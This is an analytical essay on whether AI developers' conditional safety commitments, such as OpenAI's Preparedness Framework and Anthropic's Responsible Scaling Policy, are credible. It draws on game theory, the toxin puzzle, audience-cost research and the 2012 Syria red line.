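# When AI developers and other non-state actors keep conditional safety commitments

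## What is a conditional safety commitment, and what makes one credible?

A conditional safety commitment is a public statement that its maker will take a specified protective step if a specified condition occurs. Companies that build advanced AI systems have published such statements since 2023, mostly about dangerous abilities that their models did not yet have. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains a typical example. If a model under development reaches what OpenAI calls a Critical capability threshold, the company requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

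OpenAI set Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI had no such model when it wrote the clause. It first placed one at that level in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, and was still rating new models under the framework that November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

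### The six parts

Every conditional safety commitment has a promisor, a trigger, a judge of the trigger, a response, an audience and an exit. In OpenAI's clause, the promisor is the company and the trigger is the Critical threshold. OpenAI describes the threshold in words and sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached it, but the finding depends on what the company calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

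The company that makes the promise also judges whether its conditions are met. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026 OpenAI used this power against its own commercial interest. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not "rule out" Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra. Outsiders may advise, but OpenAI makes the decision. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's later account of its safety reviews, says only that the advisory group "may" review determinations about whether a model's protections suffice.

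The clause requires OpenAI to respond by having adequate safeguards in place. When OpenAI published it, the company had not worked out which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, so in that situation it was to "halt further development" until it had specified them. How long the halt lasts therefore depends on a standard that OpenAI itself has to write. In an early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that the passages on safeguards mostly leave out how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That conclusion seems too harsh for the instruction to halt, which is clear enough, but the complaint is fair when applied to the conditions for resuming development.

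OpenAI names the public, governments and its industry peers as the audience that should be able to trust its adherence to the framework. Its employees are also part of this audience, since they may report suspected violations and ask for a summary of test results. OpenAI commits to publishing its findings for major deployments, but the Critical clause also covers models that it may never deploy, so under the framework alone the trigger could occur without the public hearing of it.

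The last part is the exit, the terms on which the promisor may stop. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as it judges that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledges the change, and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework.

### The if-then idea

Promises of this form are often called "if-then commitments". Holden Karnofsky explains the idea for newcomers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He writes that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place.

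In Karnofsky's worked example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance (he suggests anything above 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing once warning signs appear. Developers cannot test the tripwire directly, because that would involve building the weapon, so they use easier tests. They can leave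 a buffer by responding when the results suggest the ability is near.

Conditional commitments are appealing largely because people can agree to them while disagreeing about when, or whether, a dangerous ability will arrive. People who expect it soon can expect protections soon, while people who expect it late or never can expect to do little more than run tests. But a company that thinks the trigger is unlikely or far off can sign while expecting to give up almost nothing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do if the trigger came.

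Karnofsky helped originate the idea in 2023, when he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define "responsible scaling policies" and argue for them publicly. He credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to another paper. The newsletter Transformer lists METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government among the idea's pioneers. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

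Anthropic published the first such safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as a "living document", and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Sixteen companies then agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, announcing that they would have similar frameworks by the AI summit in France in early 2025. Under these commitments, "in the extreme", a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Legal requirements now overlap with these voluntary frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

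These documents differ in how many of the six parts they specify. Karnofsky observed that Google DeepMind, unlike the other two, had not tied particular safeguards to particular thresholds and decided on the response case by case. He did not condemn this looseness. His later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), compared if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from. On this view, critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions.

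That is sensible advice for a prototype, and Karnofsky is surely right that nobody could have written a mature standard in 2023. But the advice is hard to reconcile with a promise. People who rely on a promise need the response to stay in place until the trigger occurs, and a company that is free to improve its framework is also free to weaken it.

### Commitments and their neighbours

Many sentences in a safety framework sound like promises but are not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has good examples of both promises and sentences that only sound like them. Anthropic has since replaced that version with one that drops the pledge to pause. It built the 2025 version around AI Safety Levels (ASL), standards of protection that rise with a model's abilities.

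| Kind of statement | Anthropic's wording | When the company has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | If tests cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, "we will act as though" it has passed it | It does not upgrade the safeguards |
| Goal | By the time models can do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks alone, "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard | It never seriously tried |
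| Forecast | "We expect this threshold will require" the ASL-4 standards | It did not believe the forecast; a wrong guess breaks no promise |
| Current practice | "At present, all of our models must meet" the ASL-2 standards | The description was untrue on the day |

Unlike a forecast, a commitment settles in advance what the company will do in a stated case. OpenAI made a forecast in April 2025 when it wrote that "we expect to further update" the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still in progress on 18 August 2026. OpenAI had announced eleven days earlier that it could not rule out that level in Astra, so a reader who took the forecast for a promise would feel let down.

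Statements of preference are even easier to mistake for commitments. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they called on other developers to make the same commitment. Their statement ranks two outcomes, but it doesn't specify an observable trigger or who would judge whether it had been met, so an outsider could not tell when OpenAI had to act on it.

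### Threats and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of conditional statements. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) notes that a threat has to be carried out when it fails, while a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds. For example, a government that threatens sanctions has to impose them, at some loss to itself, only if the other side doesn't give way. A buyer who promises to pay on delivery has to find the money once the seller delivers.

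A pledge to pause the development of an AI model is a promise of self-restraint, and its maker may already have what it wanted by the time the promise falls due. The pledge can earn goodwill from governments, staff and the public years before the trigger, while most of the expense comes afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored.

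A pause pledge is also weaker than the buyer's promise because its trigger is harder for others to verify. Both buyer and seller can see whether the seller has delivered, but the trigger of a pause pledge is a fact about the company's own unreleased product, and the company usually runs and interprets the tests. It can therefore avoid pausing by concluding that the trigger has not occurred. It need not lie to do so, because a threshold that calls for "holistic judgment" leaves room for an honest reading that also suits the company.

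### Credibility

A conditional commitment's credibility is the probability an informed outsider should give to the promisor carrying out the promised response once the trigger has occurred. Years in which no model came near a threshold therefore don't count as years in which a company kept its word under pressure.

For a promisor that judges its own trigger, the probability has several factors:

P(follow-through | trigger) = P(declares it) × P(leaves the terms standing | declares it) × P(acts | declares it and the terms stand)

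Suppose a trigger has occurred, and an outsider estimates an 80% chance that the company will declare it. If it does, the outsider estimates a 75% chance that the company will neither use an exit nor amend the promise, and a 90% chance that it will act if the terms still bind it. The chance of the promised response is the product of the three, or 54%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can be very unlikely to break its promise openly (6% here) and still be only slightly more likely than not to respond as promised.

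Credibility is separate from sincerity. A chief executive who intends to keep a promise may be overruled or replaced, or may see the choice differently when the time comes. An insincere one may keep the promise because the consequences of breaking it would be worse. Credibility is also separate from effectiveness. A promise to install a safeguard is credible if the developer is certain to install it, but the promise is nearly useless if any skilled attacker can defeat the safeguard in an afternoon.

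Even those who make a promise sincerely face time inconsistency, because the plan that is best to announce now may not be the best one to carry out later. Despite his advocacy, Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities" in the long run.

Theorists have studied several ways to narrow the gap. An audience cost is the penalty that observers impose on someone who backs down from a public commitment, such as customers leaving or legislators no longer trusting the company. Tying hands means raising the penalty for breaking the commitment later. A company that publishes a precise trigger does this to some degree, because it makes a retreat easier to see. Sinking costs means spending something now that one cannot recover, to show that one is serious. For example, a developer might build the secure facilities for a dangerous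 model long before it has one. A hostage is something of value that the promisor forfeits if it breaks its word, such as a large sum placed with a third party. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes no such forfeit. If someone substantiates a violation, the company promises to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and it decides for itself what that is.

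## Why might a company break a promise it meant?

Even a company that means its pledge to pause has less reason to keep it once the trigger is reached, because by then it has received most of the benefit and still faces most of the burden. This problem is called time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic treatment of it and focuses on governments.

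In the simplest of their examples, a government does not want houses on a flood plain, but if houses stand there it would rather pay for flood defences than let them flood. If people were sure that it would never build defences, they would not live there. But they can see that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers put up dams and levees. The government's goals never change, but by doing what is best at each stage it ends up paying to protect houses it did not want. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would refuse protection. Inventors would expect this and have less reason to invent.

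Kydland and Prescott also give a general version with two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and everyone agrees on a measure S of how well things turn out. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect later. A government planning in advance would choose π₂ so that:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

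The last term, with the square brackets, is the effect that expecting the later policy had on people's earlier decisions. By the second period those decisions, x₁, are fixed, so a government that chooses afresh drops the term and usually arrives at a different π₂. With a pause pledge, x₁ would include a legislator's decision not to regulate and an engineer's decision to join the company, both made before the company has to pause.

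In this model, later policymakers break earlier promises because nothing makes them count the effect of their choices on what people expected earlier. They do this even though they weigh the entire future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even without a conflict of interest, in a society of identical households with identical tastes. A company and the public want different things, so the company also has an ordinary temptation to break its word.

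Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years.

### Reasoning back from the trigger

Backward induction is a way to predict a series of decisions by working out the last one first. The philosopher David Gauthier gives an example in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he has no particular feeling for his neighbour. Once she had helped him, helping her in return would take work and gain him nothing, so he would not do it. She can work this out, so she doesn't help him. Both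 harvest alone, although he would have been better off exchanging help with her.

Game theorists call a set of plans subgame perfect if each player's plan remains their best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points nobody expects to reach. The farmer's plan to return the help fails this test at the last step. By the same reasoning, outsiders should believe a pause pledge only if pausing will be the company's best choice once the trigger has occurred. Outsiders seldom know enough about a company's costs to be sure of this, so they have to estimate how likely it is.

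### A model of follow-through

A simple model helps in estimating that probability. The company follows through if:

C ≤ d(R + L + B) + V

C is the cost of the response, including any ground lost to rivals. The chance that someone detects a breach is d. If that happens, the company suffers a reputational loss R, pays a legal penalty L and forfeits a hostage B. V is the value the company itself puts on avoiding the harm, and it is outside the brackets because the harm does not depend on whether anyone detects the breach. The people in charge when the company must decide estimate all of these quantities.

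Suppose a developer's model has reached a threshold (all the numbers are invented). An outsider thinks the response is equally likely to cost any amount between $2 billion and $12 billion. R, L and B add up to $5 billion, V is $2 billion and d is 0.6. The company will therefore pay at most 0.6 × $5 billion + $2 billion = $5 billion to keep its word. Three tenths of the range is at or below that figure, so the probability of follow-through is 0.3.

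| Chance of detection | Further hostage | Most the company will pay | Probability of follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | $5 billion | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | $3 billion | $6.8 billion | 0.48 |
| 1 | None | $7 billion | 0.50 |
| 1 | $3 billion | $10 billion | 0.80 |

A company is 20 percentage points more likely to keep its promise when only certain detection is added, and 18 points more likely when only a hostage is added, meaning something it forfeits if caught breaking the promise. Adding both raises the probability by 50 points, because the forfeit deters a company more when it expects to be caught.

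A company usually has more than one way out of a promise. It can keep quiet about the trigger, in which case d may be low, or openly rewrite the promise, in which case d is 1 but the penalty may be small. A company looking for a way out would choose the one with the lowest expected penalty, so that is the penalty that matters. If an open amendment would cost the company in the example only $1 billion, it would pay no more than $3 billion to keep the original promise, and the probability would fall to 0.1 however severely others punished a secret breach.

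The example also leaves out any connection between the terms. Suppose that the response costs more than $7 billion only when close rivals are pressing ahead, and that observers then partly excuse a company for doing the same, so that R falls by $3 billion. In the last row of the table, the company would now pay at most $7 billion whenever the response costs more than that. The probability drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the same as without the further hostage. Other connections would help, since an alarming test result might raise V at the same time as the model's commercial promise raises C.

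V can also change suddenly if the leadership changes. With the other figures as in the first row, a chief executive who gave no weight to the harm would follow through with probability 0.1, and one who valued avoiding it at $6 billion would follow through with probability 0.7.

V is also the term that a company can most easily persuade itself to lower. Its executives estimate the harm when they already know how much a high estimate would cost them. They may sincerely decide that the existing safeguards are nearly good enough, that a rival will soon create the same danger anyway, or even that pausing would do harm by handing the lead to a less careful developer. In that last case V is negative, and at minus $1 billion the company in the first row never follows through. Outsiders should therefore put less weight on V than on penalties that other people impose, even when a company's leaders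 talk mostly about the harm they want to prevent.

### The toxin puzzle

Could a company keep a costly promise simply because it had made it? Philosophers have argued over a purer version of this question. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, you will receive the money hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

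You would gladly drink the toxin if that were the only way to get a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. A penalty for not drinking would give you a reason to drink. Kavka's character considers signing a contract to give all his assets to his least favourite political party if he fails to drink, and even hiring a hitman, but the billionaire's terms forbid such arrangements. In the model, C is a day's illness and everything on the other side of the inequality is zero.

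Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. You have strong reasons to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that ordinary rational people could not form this intention just by deciding to.

If that is right, executives who clearly foresee that breaking a pledge will be their best choice cannot fully mean it. Those who mean a pledge and later break it have usually misjudged the costs and penalties, or seen them change. Misjudging them is easy when the trigger seems years away. Unlike Kavka's character, companies can arrange outside penalties for themselves, and because nobody can scan their intentions, they can also collect the reward for a promise they don't mean.

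Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) raised a similar problem about nuclear weapons. A nation believes it can prevent an attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because a bluff would probably be discovered. It also knows that retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong. Kavka argues that it could be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. He also argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention, and might therefore be right to try to corrupt himself, for instance by trying to become someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives.

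According to Kavka, a defender might hand the decision to people known to be eager to retaliate, to machines programmed to do so, or to the defender's own future self. A company can also choose who will make its later decisions, but its task is morally easier because the response it has promised is protective. It needs successors who care more about the harm than market incentives would lead them to, and it can look for them without corrupting anybody.

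### Keeping a promise because one made it

Gauthier rejects Kavka's conclusion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defends a theory of constrained maximisation. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, the theory holds that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the best results one can get in dealing with them. It is then rational to act on the disposition, even when another act would bring better results at the time.

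*Assure and Threaten* recasts the argument as one about deliberation. It holds that we should judge a way of deciding by all its effects, including the offers it lets us make. A farmer who considers each act separately will always harvest alone, while one who returns help because he sincerely said he would gets the help, and so does better by the first farmer's own standards. Gauthier would drink the toxin. He notes that most people would agree to spend a night tied to a couch, with a tube ready to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to get the million. He argues that simply making up one's mind to drink it is less trouble.

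An objector can grant that being resolute is worthwhile and still deny that drinking the toxin is rational once the money is in the bank. Gauthier replies that the objector's kind of rationality defeats its own purpose, since a person who has it must find ways to get around it. That seems a fair criticism of the standard theory as advice. Outsiders judging a pledge need to know whether the people running the company actually think as Gauthier does, but they don't need to settle whether he is right.

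Gauthier asks you to keep a promise only if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Suppose the pledge in the earlier example had already won the company trust worth $7 billion, and pausing turns out to cost $6 billion. The inequality predicts a breach, since the company will pay only $5 billion. But keeping the promise would leave it 7 + 2 − 6 = $3 billion better off than never having promised, so by Gauthier's test it should pause. A company that followed the test would pause at any cost up to $9 billion, and the probability of follow-through would rise from 0.3 to 0.7.

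A second farming example of Gauthier's shows why the remaining 0.3 is a serious gap. If a farmer and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of one worth nothing, for an expected value of 6.4. Without the exchange he gets 5, so he expects to do better by promising to return her help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than never having made it, and by his own test he may break it. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, nothing if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. With an 80% chance of getting her help back, she expects only 8 from helping, so she refuses to help. A pause pledge carries a similar risk, because when the company signs, nobody knows what the response will cost.

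Gauthier answers by judging whole policies instead of single promises. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, even after counting its effect on the firm's reputation, and still be rational if the firm is better off with the policy than without it. An AI developer might treat a costly pause as part of a general policy of keeping its word. But Gauthier sets a limit, using the example of what he calls apocalyptic threats. If carrying out a threat would do an agent more harm than the whole policy could ever do it good, a rational agent would not carry it out and so could not sincerely make it. The same limit would apply to promises, and a pause that ruined the company would exceed it.

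Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence as rational, but by 1994 he thought that threats taken singly usually fail his test, because carrying out a failed threat leaves you worse off than never having made it. Pause pledges are promises, so they are more likely to pass. MacIntosh has since found problems with both versions of Gauthier's view and proposed a replacement in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*.

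Edward McClennen reached a similar position in a 1990 book with his theory of resolute choice. A "sophisticated" chooser applies backward induction to herself, predicting what she will want later and adopting only plans that her later self will carry out. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan overall and later acts on it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise choose differently.

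### When the decision-makers change

These replies work best for a single person who makes a plan, benefits from it and later carries it out. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a critical chapter on the theory, argues that acting on an earlier plan requires both memory and evaluation. A company's published promise and minutes serve as its memory, but its evaluations depend on who is in charge.

A chief executive who takes over after the promise was made did not adopt the plan and may have opposed it, so her own past decision can't be her reason for carrying it out. A defender of resolute choice could tell her to ask what she would have resolved in her predecessor's place. But if she cares less about the harm than her predecessor did, or expects a higher cost, the answer may be that she would never have made the promise.

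Gauthier's test applies better here if the agent is the company itself. The company keeps the customers and goodwill that the pledge brought in when its chief executive leaves, so a successor can still ask whether it is better off than if it had never promised. But someone has to want to make that comparison. Directors who judge her on future results will treat the earlier gains as already secured, like the million dollars in the toxin puzzle once the afternoon comes and it is time to drink.

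Suppose the executive who made the pledge accepts Gauthier's test, so the probability that she follows through is 0.7. A likely successor would consider only future costs and penalties, which lowers the probability to 0.3. If there is an even chance that she will have left by the time the trigger occurs, an outsider should put the company's credibility at 0.5. Her character matters a good deal, but only while she has the job, whereas penalties in a contract or law also apply to her successor.

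## What do threats and promises between states teach, and what changes when a company makes them?

Governments had to make hard-to-keep promises believable long before AI companies did. After 1945 the United States took on security commitments around the world and needed others to believe that it would go to war to honor them (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). A Soviet leader could reasonably doubt that a president would fight for West Berlin once American cities were at risk.

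Schelling argued that a government can gain by giving up some of its choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so if the other driver sees this in time, she has to swerve to avoid a crash. The tactic fails if she isn't looking or has thrown out her own wheel too.

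Governments can rarely remove an option so completely, but they can make it much worse. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but an attack would have killed American soldiers, and a president would then have found it very hard to do nothing. Similarly, an AI company cannot make itself unable to train a model without handing control of its computers to somebody else, so it usually has to rely on making a breach painful for itself.

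### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon turned this idea into a theory of audience costs. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more a leader suffers for backing down. Leaders who are unwilling to fight therefore have reason to back down early, and those who stay in reveal something about how determined they are.

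*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compared tying hands with sinking costs. Suppose a government will lose 5 units of political support if it makes a public threat and then backs down (all the numbers are invented). A determined government would be 2 units better off fighting than giving way, so it would fight anyway and never lose that support. A half-hearted government would be 3 units worse off fighting. It would normally give way, but once it has made the threat it will fight too, because losing 3 is better than losing 5. If backing down lost it only 1 unit, the half-hearted government would back down, and an opponent who knew this should give the threat less weight.

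Sinking costs can show how much a government cares about an ally, but it doesn't give the government any new reason to fight, because the money is gone whatever happens next. If a government that cares a great deal gains 10 from deterring an attack, and one that cares little gains 4, only the first has a reason to spend 6 on sending troops. An opponent can therefore infer from the spending which kind of government it faces.

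In the inequality from the previous section, C ≤ d(R + L + B) + V, tying hands raises R, the reputational loss from a breach. Sinking costs changes none of the terms, but it can be evidence that V, the value the promisor puts on avoiding the harm, was already high.

Leaders in Fearon's models never bluff in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, because a signal that a bluffer would also be willing to send would not convince anyone. In practice, a government that mobilises its army pays for it whatever happens, but also improves its chances of winning a war. Slantchev (2005) put both effects into one model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* and found that bluffing became possible again.

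Tying hands is dangerous in a military crisis because if both governments lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither wanted. A company that locks itself into pausing creates no such danger. If it chose its trigger badly, it may face a pointless delay, but that is much less harmful than a war, so companies have a better case for tying their hands than governments do.

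### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

The theory depends on people caring whether a leader's actions match earlier words. Fearon separated this from the harm a leader suffers by giving way on the issue itself, even without having made a threat. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) designed an experiment to separate the two. American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out. Others read that the president threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion continued. The invader took over its neighbour in both versions, so any difference in approval of the president came from the empty threat.

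Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy. Tomz's evidence suggested that people worried about the international reputation of their country or its leader. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon, Weeks and colleagues repeated an audience-cost experiment in seven democracies and got broadly similar results (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments Beyond the United States*, 2024).

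A 16-point drop is large for a president, but a threat's credibility also depends on what the president would lose by carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not measured that loss, and ran two large survey experiments that recorded presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Similarly, a company that would lose 16% of its customers by breaking a pledge to pause might still break it if pausing would lose it 30%.

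Other experiments suggest that the penalty for inconsistency is smaller and easier to avoid than Tomz's result implies. Part of the drop in approval comes from people who object to a president threatening force at all, and experiments that separated this objection from the objection to backing down found both. A pledge to pause does not threaten force, so only the objection to inconsistency would apply to a company. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz 2012) found that presidents lost much less support if they explained a retreat by citing new information. An AI developer is always learning more about its models, so it could usually give such an explanation.

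Historians and political scientists have also looked for audience costs in real crises and found little evidence of them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which the domestic penalty for not carrying out a threat made much difference. Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020).

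If audience costs give elected leaders an advantage, democracies' threats should succeed more often than those of other governments. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, argued that the statistical evidence for this claim was weak. Earlier researchers had mostly used data on military disputes, many of which involved no coercive threat. Downes and Sechser instead used data on demands backed by threats of force, and found no sign that democracies did better.

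One objection to the historical evidence is that leaders who expect serious consequences for breaking a threat will avoid making one they might have to break. The prospect of these consequences may therefore influence leaders most in the cases where historians never see the consequences occur. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think leaders do so mainly because empty threats make bad policy.

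Whether or not Snyder and Borghard are right that audience costs are rare, their explanations are useful. Leaders prefer to keep their options open, and an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which Snyder and Borghard cite, found no threat that created a commitment the government did not already have. When leaders did make threats, they left loopholes. President Eisenhower's government, for instance, promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who wanted to retreat could argue that the threat did not cover what the opponent had done, or that some less drastic step had already fulfilled it. A developer can similarly decide that its model has not reached the threshold, or that a software filter will do in place of a pause.

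The public also cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to fight. I think this is their most worrying finding for anyone relying on a pause pledge, since many of a developer's customers and investors want the product that the pledge would hold back.

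### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama told reporters that a "red line" for the United States would be "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around or being used in Syria's civil war. He said this would change his "calculus". The trigger was recognisable, but it was unclear how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch". Obama did not specify the response either, warning only of "enormous consequences", which most listeners took as a threat of military force.

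In June 2013 the White House announced that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and promised more military support for the opposition. On 21 August rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429. Obama decided to order air strikes, but on 31 August he announced that he would first ask Congress to authorise them. Neither chamber held a final vote. In mid-September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and by June 2014 international inspectors had overseen the removal of the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared.

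Obama's wording leaves it unclear whether he kept his word. He didn't if he promised an air strike, but he arguably did if he promised only that Syria would face serious consequences of some kind, since the threat of strikes probably helped to get most of the arsenal out of the country. But the removal was incomplete, and investigators for the United Nations and the world's chemical weapons watchdog later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. President Donald Trump responded to the attack within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase, so in this case a change of leader made a forceful response more likely.

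The domestic reaction fits Snyder and Borghard's account, because most Americans judged Obama mainly on the policy. Foreign-policy experts criticised him for years, but most Americans had opposed the strikes. About two-thirds told the Pew Research Center that September that they approved of his decision to delay them and try diplomacy.

A company with a vaguely worded pledge could follow the same course. It might acknowledge a dangerous ability only after months of smaller warnings, announce that it intends to act, and then settle on a response it had not mentioned before. That response might protect people better than what it originally pledged. But outsiders would have to judge it from scratch, under time pressure and with less information than the company has, and a commitment made in advance was supposed to spare them that.

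### How companies differ from states

Voters can remove a government that breaks its word, and allies can stop cooperating with it. An AI company answers mainly to its customers, investors and staff. This makes its promises less credible, because the people a dangerous model would harm may be none of these, and investors may gain from a breach. Authoritarian governments are perhaps a closer comparison than democracies, since they don't answer to voters either. Quek notes research that finds audience costs under authoritarian governments too. Powerful insiders can impose these costs if they have a reason to punish the leader and can act together. A developer's senior researchers are in that position if they care about the pledge and would be hard to replace.

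An audience can punish a broken commitment only if it knows about the breach. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise the public has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy has failed. Reporters can see whether an army has moved, but they can't see the results of a company's unpublished tests unless an insider passes them on.

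Companies can use courts to make their promises more credible, a large advantage that states mostly lack. A company can sign a contract to pay a large sum if it breaks a promise, and a court can make it pay. A legislature can also turn the promise into a legal duty. No court can reliably force a great power to go to war for an ally or to stay out of a war. But a voluntary policy with no contract or statute behind it makes little use of this advantage.

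States also last longer than companies. Countries rarely disappear, and most treaties continue to bind them after an election. A company can merge with a rival, sell a model, move its research into a new subsidiary or close down, and a buyer may not adopt the seller's safety policy. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so once it is close to bankruptcy, a penalty of $10 billion may deter it no more than a penalty of $1 billion. Both problems make a company's promises less credible, especially promises about events many years away.

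Changes of leadership are harder to compare between states and companies. An American president's term has a known end date, while a founder who controls a company may run it for decades, which can make the founder's promises more credible. But a board can dismiss a chief executive overnight, and shares can change hands every day. The people who apply a safety policy may leave even if the chief executive stays. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its AI safety teams had recently left, and that its head of ethics had left after less than a year. Fast, unpredictable turnover probably lowers the credibility of a company without a secure controlling owner.

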